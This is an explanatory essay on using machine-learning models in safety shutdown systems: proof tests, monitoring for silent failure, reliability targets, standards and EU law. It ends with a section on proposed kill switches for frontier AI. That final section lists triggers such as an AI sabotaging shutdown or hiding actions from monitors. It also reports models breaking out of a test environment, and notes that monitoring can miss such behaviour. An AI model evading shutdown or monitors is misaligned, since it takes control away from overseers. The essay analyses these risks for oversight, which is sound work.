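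While the test data are in the system, the model can't respond to a real danger. A tokamak can run its tests between discharges. A plant that runs continuously could have two channels, either of which can trip the system, and test one while the other keeps monitoring the plant. With a single channel, the test has to fit between two real calculations. If the tank's model needs 50 milliseconds and runs once a second, there is plenty of time. But if a model uses the last few minutes of data, the system must restore its stored measurements after the test, or the test episode will distort the model's next real scores.

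Each test also has to send the trip command to a recorder instead of the valve. If someone forgets to end this bypass, the model can no longer stop the plant. A separate timer can end it after two seconds, and the pressure switch can stay connected throughout. A daily two-second test removes the model's protection for about 0.002% of the time. The valve needs its own test because the diverted command never reaches it.

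Known-input tests miss any fault upstream of the point where the test data enter. Suppose a technician replaces the tank's 0–16 bar gauge with a 0–20 bar gauge but leaves the software settings unchanged. At 10 bar, the new gauge sends 12 milliamps, which the software converts to 8 bar. A test episode that enters after this conversion would still cause a trip. To find the fault, the technician has to apply a known pressure to the gauge itself. The equivalent for a camera is to put a dummy in front of the lens. These physical tests take more work, so plants will probably run them less often.

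Passing the test is also weak evidence about kinds of danger that are missing from the test set. If engineers retrain the model on the test episodes, it may memorise them without getting better at recognising similar dangers. Engineers therefore have to keep these episodes out of the training data, and they should regularly add new ones to the test set. Choosing between versions of a model by their test results causes a similar problem, because the version with the best results may merely suit those episodes.

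Engineers can only estimate what share of faults a test would reveal. Kriescher notes that even for valves, published estimates often rest on expert judgement. His two methods of calculating the share differed by up to 3% for full-closure tests and up to 22% for partial-movement tests. Estimates for a neural network will be rougher still, because nobody has a list of the ways it can fail like the fairly short one that exists for a valve.

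### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of L per year, and each one stays hidden until the next test. If the tests are a time T apart, the chance of a fault between two tests is about L × T. The fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the interval, so it lasts for T/2 on average before the test reveals it. The share of time without protection is therefore

(L × T) × (T/2) / T = L × T / 2

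With one fault in five years, L is 0.2. The model is then unavailable 0.2 × 1/2 = 10% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.03% of the time with daily tests. The formula is an approximation for small L × T, and the exact figure for yearly tests is 9.4%.

These figures cover only faults that the test can reveal. The last column of the table assumes that the routine test misses one fault in ten and that a thorough yearly test, which includes the gauge, finds the rest.

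| Interval between routine tests | Unavailable if the test reveals every fault | Unavailable if it misses one fault in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10% |
| One month | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| One day | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| One hour | 0.001% | 1.0% |

In the last column, testing every hour instead of every day barely reduces unavailability, because nearly all that remains comes from faults the routine test can't reveal. If there were no yearly test and these faults stayed hidden for ten years, they alone would make the model unavailable nearly 10% of the time. Once tests are daily, widening what they cover is more useful than running them more often.

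### Comparing the model with other evidence

Between tests, engineers can compare the model's predictions with independent measurements. Process plants already use "soft sensors", models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *How do you know when a soft sensor … has silently gone wrong?* recommends regularly comparing the estimates with independent samples and considers scheduled recalibration insufficient. This is one person's opinion, but it seems right, because recalibrating against a faulty sensor would build the fault into the model.

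A forecasting model is easier to check than most because the quantity it predicts can be measured later. If the tank's model predicts the pressure five minutes ahead, engineers can compare every forecast with the actual reading. But almost all of these comparisons come from normal running, so they give little evidence of how well the model would predict a dangerous rise.

A second model that cannot trip the system can run in parallel with the first. If the two models used to disagree on 0.5% of readings and now disagree on 4%, something has changed. The comparison works best if the models have different weaknesses. Kaakai and Raffi make this a design principle for monitors, which should not share a dangerous failure mode with the model they check.

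Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a second model with a few correct answers, or labels. The second model judges the main model's answers on unlabelled data, and the labelled data correct the second model's bias:

estimated error rate = errors according to the second model (unlabelled data) + [true errors − errors according to the second model] (labelled data)

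Suppose the second model rejects 8% of the main model's answers on unlabelled data. On labelled data, it rejects 9% of the answers, but 12% of all the answers are wrong. The estimated error rate on the unlabelled data is then 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. The method raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error rate since the start has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. At each step, the monitor had one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. A few labels therefore improved detection more than the second model did.

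The settings permitted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which is high. Averaging from the start also makes the method slow to detect a late failure. Suppose a model has had a 5% error rate for a year, the alarm limit is 10%, and the model then starts getting every answer wrong. The average would take about 20 days to pass the limit. After ten years at 5%, it would take about 200. Engineers could restart the average every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

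### When the alarms stop

The model's own scores are easy to monitor, and a sudden absence of alarms can be as informative as a sudden increase. Suppose the tank's model normally raises two spurious alarms a month. If they are independent, the chance of two months without any is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Two such months are therefore a good reason to investigate, though operators may be inclined to welcome the quiet.

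This check takes longer when a better model raises fewer spurious alarms. With one spurious alarm a year, engineers would have to wait four years for equally strong evidence. They can get it sooner by also counting moderate scores that are too low to cause a trip. If the score normally rises above 0.1 twice an hour, two hours without such a rise are as suspicious as two months without an alarm. Counting these rises would quickly reveal a frozen score, but not a model that has lost only its response to danger and still responds to ordinary fluctuations.

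Engineers can also watch for changes in the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that statistical tests on inputs can be too sensitive because they don't account for the model's performance. For example, a new feedstock may change the tank's usual temperature without affecting the model's accuracy.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that using more samples in each comparison generally improved detection but delayed the result, because the monitor had to collect and process them first. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test cases, but only 694 counted as valid detections. In the other 106, it raised an alarm before the change began or also raised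 one on a comparison stream in which nothing changed. A test without such streams would give a perfect score to a monitor that always raises an alarm eventually.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Some faults are visible only over a certain length of time. Kaakai and Raffi propose three monitors for the same model. The present-time monitor checks each input or output as it arrives. The near-past monitor checks recent results for patterns such as an unexpected oscillation, in which each value may be acceptable on its own. The near-future monitor extends the current trend to predict whether the output will soon leave its permitted range.

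They reported results only for the present-time monitor, which checked the brightness and blur of the weld photographs at Renault. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, it detected 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The other two monitors were still in development, so the evidence doesn't yet show how much combining the three monitors would help.

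A comparison with recent data may miss a slow fault, because a running average follows the drift. Comparing this month's bearing temperatures with those from the first month of service would reveal the drift, provided that engineers allow for differences in season and load.

### Detecting deterioration without labels

Several recent methods try to detect a drop in a model's accuracy without using any correct answers for the new data. They test a batch of inputs as a whole, whereas the detectors of unfamiliar inputs in the runway experiment tested one image at a time.

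Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. **Training.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average of this range gives the model's normal answer.
2. **Calibration.** The monitor takes many batches of normal data. For each batch, it samples several sets of answers from the range and notes the largest share that differs from the normal answers.
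3. **Service.** The monitor does the same with new, unlabelled data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the normal batches.

Suppose the largest disagreement is below 7 answers in 90% of normal batches of 50. If it reaches 15 answers in a new batch, many plausible versions of the model no longer agree, so the model has probably become less reliable.

The researchers tested D3M on three kinds of data known to reduce the model's accuracy. The table shows the share of batches on which D3M raised an alarm, with the false-alarm rate held below 10%.

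| Change in the data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

Larger batches usually helped, but the results for heart disease varied greatly between runs. The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. According to the theory, the method fails in some cases however much data it has, but training a more accurate model makes these cases less likely.

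A newer method, CALD, suits models that make predictions from tables of data by reading labelled examples together with the new inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain the model's output stage to answer correctly on a small set of familiar, labelled examples and to change its earlier answers on the new batch. These aims conflict if the new batch is also familiar, so the error on the labelled examples stays high. The model can achieve both more easily if the batch is very different, so an unusually low error on the labelled examples is a warning. The monitor resets the model before each check.

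The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with two models, using batches of 128 and a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data. Seven datasets contained a change that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of the two models detected at least 99% of the changed batches in six of these and 71% in the seventh. The choice of model matters a great deal, since one model detected only 19% of the changed batches of tissue images and the other detected all of them.

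CALD was less reliable at ignoring harmless changes. On bank-marketing data, for example, it raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches although accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points. It still had the best overall balance among the 16 methods compared. The researchers chose a setting for the main results using known examples of changed data, so their mathematical limit on false alarms doesn't cover those results. They report that a fixed setting performed similarly on average.

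Neither method can replace known-input tests on a safety shutdown. CALD's stated scope excludes engineering errors, adversarial inputs and changes in what the correct answer is. More importantly, both methods test for a fall in average accuracy. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that stops recognising any dangerous cases loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, far below the 4.8 points that separated harmful from harmless changes in the CALD experiments. A batch of 128 cases would usually contain no dangerous ones. These methods are better suited to detecting changes in conditions, which can prompt engineers to run the known-input tests early.

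### Retesting after a change

Scheduled tests cover faults that arise at unpredictable times, but many faults begin at a known time, when someone changes the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that evidence from one configuration can't be presumed valid after a material change. Engineers who retrain the model, replace a sensor or edit the threshold should therefore repeat the full set of tests before the system returns to service. After a sensor replacement, the test has to begin at the sensor, as the example of the wrongly scaled gauge shows.

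After a model is retrained, comparing it with the old version is more informative than a pass-or-fail test. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded episodes and examine every case where only one of them trips. The new version can then run alongside the old one for a few weeks while the old one still controls the trip. This parallel run mainly reveals new spurious trips, since real dangers are unlikely to occur in that time.

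Engineers should keep the old version available in case the new one fails later. They should store the network with its own threshold, input scaling and detector settings, because it works correctly only with those. They should also practise switching back. If they have replaced a sensor in the meantime, they need to retest the old version too.

### Acting on a failed test

Detecting a fault protects people only if someone acts on it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several recent label-free methods, including D3M, and finds that none connects its alarms to a response procedure. The D3M researchers suggest that hospitals could log the alarms for a committee to review periodically. Periodic review may suit a model that advises doctors, but it is far too slow for a shutdown system.

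If the plant keeps running for a time R after each failed test, the share of time without protection rises by L × R. With one fault every five years, a one-day delay adds about 0.05%, twice the unavailability that remains with daily testing. A one-week delay adds about 0.4%, which cancels about half the benefit of testing daily instead of monthly.

On the tank, a failed known-input test should therefore withdraw the run permission automatically. A statistical warning is weaker evidence, so the first response can be to run those tests immediately and compare the gauge with an independent one. The shift supervisor should be responsible for these checks, with a deadline measured in hours and the authority to stop the plant without asking the production manager. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitoring gives little protection if the people in charge lack the information,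 time or authority to intervene.

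## How reliable can such a shutdown be shown to be, and what do the rules accept?

Tests in service show whether a model has stopped working, but to decide whether to rely on it, engineers also need to know how often it will miss a danger while working as designed. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that the safety function fails when a demand arrives. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, gives a band of PFD for each safety integrity level (SIL). The last column of the table applies these bands to the pressure tank, which faces one demand in ten years.

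| Level | PFD | Average time between missed trips on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | From 1% to just under 10% | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | From 0.1% to just under 1% | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | From 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

### Random faults and built-in mistakes

Hardware often fails at random. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of thousands of similar valves, then use that rate and the interval between tests to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or similar factors.

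A model's misses are systematic too, because the same input produces the same wrong answer every time. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue that it still makes sense to set a probability target for a learned component's misses, because some weaknesses will almost certainly remain after development and engineers can estimate how often the inputs that trigger them will occur. Existing standards set no such targets for software.

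Suppose the tank's sensor, logic solver and valve together have a PFD of 0.5%, and the model misses 4% of demands. The trip works only if both the hardware and the model work. If their failures are independent, the PFD of the whole function is

1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.0448, or about 4.5%

This is within the band for SIL 1 and far from SIL 2. Better hardware would hardly help, because the total would still be 4% with perfect hardware. Getting the total below 1% with the existing hardware would require a model that misses no more than about 0.5% of demands.

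The 4% also has to be a cautious estimate. If it came from 4 misses in 100 test demands, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 9%. The whole function would then have a PFD of up to 9.4%, which is just inside SIL 1.

A PFD in the right band isn't enough to claim a SIL. IEC 61508 also limits the SIL that can be claimed for a design without redundancy, prescribes methods for avoiding systematic faults at every stage of development, and requires an independent assessment. Those methods assume that engineers can check the software against a written specification. A learned function largely lacks one, so much of the usual evidence doesn't exist.

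The PFD bands apply only to functions that face at most one demand a year. For functions that face more frequent demands, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. Suppose people walk into a robot cell ten times an hour and the model misses 1% of them. The model then misses one person every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet the limit, it would have to miss fewer than one person in a million.

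### How many demands a test needs

If a model misses a share p of demands, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p if a system with miss rate p would have had a 5% chance or less of handling every test demand without a miss. For p = 1%, that takes 299 independent demands with no misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

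| Claim, at 95% confidence | Demands needed with no misses | Demands needed with one miss | Time to collect the no-miss evidence on one tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 | 290 years |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 | About 3,000 years |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 30,000 years |

A hundred identical tanks would produce about ten demands a year, so demonstrating the first claim would take three years and demonstrating the second would take thirty. Few models would stay unchanged for that long, and each retraining restarts the count.

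A good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true miss rate of 4% is well inside the SIL 1 band, but it has only a 31% chance of getting through 29 demands without a miss. To have a fair chance of passing, engineers need either a much better model than the claim requires or a larger test that tolerates a few misses. They also have to fix the size of the test in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding demands until the result looks good.

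Simulation can supply thousands of demands in a day, but the calculation is valid only if they are independent and representative. If an engineer makes 300 test episodes by adding small variations to 10 simulated accidents, the test provides little more evidence than 10 independent episodes would. If a fifth of real demands come from a blocked outlet, which the simulation leaves out, a model that never detects a blocked outlet could pass all 299 test demands and still miss 20% of real ones.

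The disruption system on the EXL-50U tokamak missed 17.6% of disruptions in its online test, a rate too high even for SIL 1. Such a system can prevent much damage to the machine, but it should not be called a safety function with a SIL.

### What a second channel adds

A designer who can't prove that one channel is good enough might add another. Suppose either of two channels can trip the system, and that channel A misses 5% of demands and channel B misses 1%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

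0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

This is in the SIL 3 band. But suppose B misses a fifth of the demands that A misses:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

The pair now misses 20 times as many demands and falls just short of SIL 2. Since B misses only 1% of demands in total, A must also miss every danger that B misses, so A adds no protection.

Showing that A and B rarely miss the same dangers takes about as much evidence as testing the pair directly. To claim that B misses fewer than 10% of the dangers that A misses, engineers need 29 demands that A missed and B caught. If A misses 5% of demands, they would have to run about 580 to get those 29. The result would support a joint miss rate below about 0.5%. Supporting the same claim by testing the pair as a single system takes 598 demands without a joint miss.

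A conventional second channel makes a stronger case, because engineers know how it fails. For example, the contacts of a pressure switch can weld together, but this doesn't make it harder for a model to recognise a pressure rise. Engineers still have to look for shared causes of failure. If the switch and the model's gauge connect to the tank through the same narrow pipe, one blockage disables both.

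### Combining tests, unfamiliar conditions and runtime checks

A test shows how a model performs under the conditions of the test. Kläs and colleagues work out how to add two further kinds of evidence, about how often the system operates outside its stated conditions and about what checks during operation can catch. With four quantities, the bound is

P(missed) ≤ m(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − D)

Here m is the upper limit that testing puts on the model's miss rate, and o is the share of demands that arise outside the operational design domain (ODD). A runtime monitor catches at least a share d of the model's misses inside the ODD, and the system detects at least a share D of the demands outside it. The first term covers misses inside the ODD that the monitor doesn't catch, and the second covers demands outside the ODD. Nobody can test the model on a fair sample of everything outside its ODD, so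 the calculation assumes that the model misses every demand there.

The paper's formula leaves out the product m × o × d, which makes it slightly too optimistic. In the paper's example, the difference is less than one in a million.

Kläs and colleagues consider a car in Germany that has to recognise stop signs. The dangerous failure is to report no sign where there is one, without warning that the report may be wrong. They set a target of 0.2% for this failure, at a confidence level of 99.99%, and calculate how good the test result has to be as they add each kind of evidence.

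| Evidence taken into account | Highest miss rate the test may show |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of signs appear outside the ODD | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects trips abroad | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The limits in the table are upper confidence limits, so the number of misses in the test has to be lower than the limits themselves. If test results are the only evidence, the model must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images.

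In the third row, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses (42.5%), but a sample of that size is only enough to show that it catches about 30% at such a high confidence level. In the fourth row, half of the cases outside the ODD are cars that have left Germany, and the positioning system detects 99% of those.

The allowance for wrong labels, in the last row, cancels almost everything the runtime checks gained. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. If the test results were the only other evidence, this assumption would reduce the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. A laboratory may therefore do better to check its labels before it invests in a better monitor.

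Kläs and colleagues give no credit to advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because engineers have no representative sample of such inputs for measuring how many a detector catches. They recommend these detectors only as a last line of defence. By contrast, engineers can use data on where cars travel to estimate how often a check on the car's position will matter.

Applied to the pressure tank, the bound shows why high claims are so difficult. Suppose m is 4%, the monitor catches 30% of misses, 2% of demands arise outside the ODD and the system detects none of those. The result is

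0.04 × 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.047, or 4.7%

Even if the model never missed anything inside its ODD, the 2% would remain, which rules out SIL 2. The share of demands outside the ODD can be far larger than the share of operating time spent there. A plant may spend one hour in a thousand in unusual conditions, such as a start-up after repairs, but have a fifth of its emergencies during those hours.

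The figures in the stop-sign example are invented, and in 2022 Kläs and colleagues had not yet applied the method to a real product. The value of o usually depends partly on experts' estimates. But a claim based only on test results implicitly treats o as zero, and a written estimate is easier to challenge than an unstated assumption.

### What the safety standards allow

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains one well-known piece of advice about AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard doesn't recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The table entry is narrower than this suggests. It concerns "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning AI that corrects faults in a system, and it dates from before modern neural networks. Developers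 may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees. IEC has since been working on a third edition.

ISO/IEC's technical report, TR 5469, describes the wider position in 2024: mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report sets no requirements of its own that a product could meet. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assess it:

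- **Class I** can meet existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II** can't meet them fully, but known methods could fill the gap.
- **Class III** has no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

The class depends partly on how well people understand the subject. Engineers can check a model of the tank against physics if it follows the known relation between temperature and pressure, but they have no comparable theory of what a person looks like to a camera. The report also considers how the system uses the AI, because a model that issues a trip needs much stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers design the logic. It warns against models that keep learning in service, since their behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

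A successor, the TS 22440 series, is being developed. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for developers who put AI into safety functions, written jointly by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The third part will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but developers shouldn't design to a draft that the committees may still change.

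ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A silent model failure fits the ISO 21448 description well.

Aviation regulators are admitting machine learning in stages, and *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) recounts the early steps. The European regulator, EASA, published a roadmap in 2020 that planned to start with crew-assistance systems by 2025 and reach fully autonomous airliners by 2035. Its first guidance, in 2021, covered only the lowest level of automation, and a 2024 edition added systems that work in teams with people. This order makes sense for a technology with little reliability evidence, because a pilot can still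 act when the model doesn't. But a silent failure gives the pilot no reason to take over, so the approach works only if the pilot has other information.

### What European law requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions" in its list of high-risk products. They are in the part of the list that requires assessment by an independent body, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves. It is arguable whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before the manufacturer installs it, which is how most engineers would build a shutdown.

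The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Where software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must record data on them, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. These records could help investigators find out why a trip didn't happen.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a safety component is any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is on a list of regulated goods and needs an independent assessment. The list, as adopted in 2024, includes lifts and pressure equipment. Safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas or electricity, are also high-risk. The Act's introduction gives the example of a system that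 monitors water pressure.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness for their purpose. To achieve robustness, it suggests redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". It does not set a required probability of failure on demand (PFD) or specify whether a machine needs a backup plan or a fail-safe plan, so the designer still has to work out whether stopping is safe.

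The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Machinery Regulation will apply well before either date.

### Should a model be in the trip path at all?

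The Analog Devices post makes the main objection by citing the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who distinguished designs so simple that they obviously have no faults from designs so complicated that they have no obvious faults. A pressure switch is the first kind and a neural network is the second. This difference matters in practice because engineers can establish a switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from records of similar switches, while a model's PFD applies only to that model under the conditions in which it was tested.

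A model can still be used outside the trip path. The hydrogen forecast for ship refuelling, for example, only warns the operators, so nobody has to prove a PFD for it.

Others would also let the model trip the system, as an extra layer next to the conventional one. Another part of IEC 61508, quoted in the Analog Devices post, offers some support for this: it describes a role for AI in supervising a system through "diverse channels". Kläs and colleagues argue that even a warning function that often fails to warn can be better than no protection. If the model can only add trips and the designers claim no risk reduction for it, a silent failure leaves the plant as safe as it was without the model.

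The extra trips can still do harm. Suppose the tank has a pressure switch with a PFD of 1%, so that with one demand in ten years, it misses one every 1,000 years. A model that catches half of the dangers the switch misses would prevent 0.0005 accidents a year. But suppose it also causes two spurious trips a month, and each restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally serious accident. The restarts then add

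24 × 0.0001 = 0.0024 accidents a year

The plant would be almost three times as dangerous with the model as without it. The model improves safety only if it causes fewer than five spurious trips a year.

A second risk is that people gradually start to depend on the extra layer. After five years in which the model always tripped first, a manager might reasonably ask why the plant tests its pressure switch so often. If the plant then tests the switch less often, the model has become part of the safety case even though no one has shown how reliable it is.

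So a model seems worth adding to the tank's trip path only if its spurious trips are rare and the switch keeps its full test schedule. The case is much stronger where no fixed limit can act in time, as on a tokamak, because running without a model there means less protection. Designers should then state the measured miss rate and limit the harm in other ways, for instance by running the plasma at lower energy until the predictor has a better record.

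### Emergency shutoffs for frontier AI

In 2026, legislators proposed "kill switches" that would shut down the AI system itself, in this case frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. As with a trip on a pressure vessel, the question is what has to happen before the shutdown.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, and a company that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The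 company, not the government, would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The trigger is a decision by the Secretary of Homeland Security that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
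- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

The bill therefore specifies which events justify a stop, but not how to detect them. The only measurable limits are the figures for deaths and damage, which a system passes only after the harm is done. Concealment is the hardest case, because if a system successfully hides its actions from a monitor, the Secretary has nothing to act on. The arrangement resembles a plant shutdown that trips only when an alarm arrives, and the alarm could come very late, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

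The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes stopping a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's emergency power is narrower because it applies only after an incident has occurred. Under a separate clause, the department is to consider milder measures when there is evidence of a credible risk, such as slowing the system or moving essential services to a backup. The department must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, much as an engineer would ask whether stopping is safe.

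The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sponsors cited this incident as a reason for the bill, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

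California is considering a broader trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, ordered a review in September 2026. His order did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that under the resulting recommendations, released in November, officials could halt a model before harm occurs if they had evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The shutdown order would apply while a court reviewed it. The recommendations have no legal force unless the state legislature adopts them.

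This trigger also depends on a judgement about evidence, not on a measurement or threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as a last resort if a company refuses to act. The panel would at least improve the supply of evidence by cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and having independent auditors test the models. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that independent experts would repeat such tests regularly. Like a proof test of a shutdown valve, which doesn't reveal whether the sensor works, these tests wouldn't show whether the need for a shutdown would be detected.

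Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises the proposals on similar grounds, because it remains unclear who triggers the stop, what it switches off and when it is justified. The scope of the stop matters as much as the trigger. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment. The article also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency control may have to cut an agent's network access as well as stop its processes.

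The same article describes an OpenAI rule with a much more definite trigger. The company says that when its monitoring raises an alert of the most severe kind, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity is therefore meant to stop if staff remain unsure, as in run-permission logic. But the 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring pages someone, so the activity continues if the monitoring misses the dangerous behaviour.
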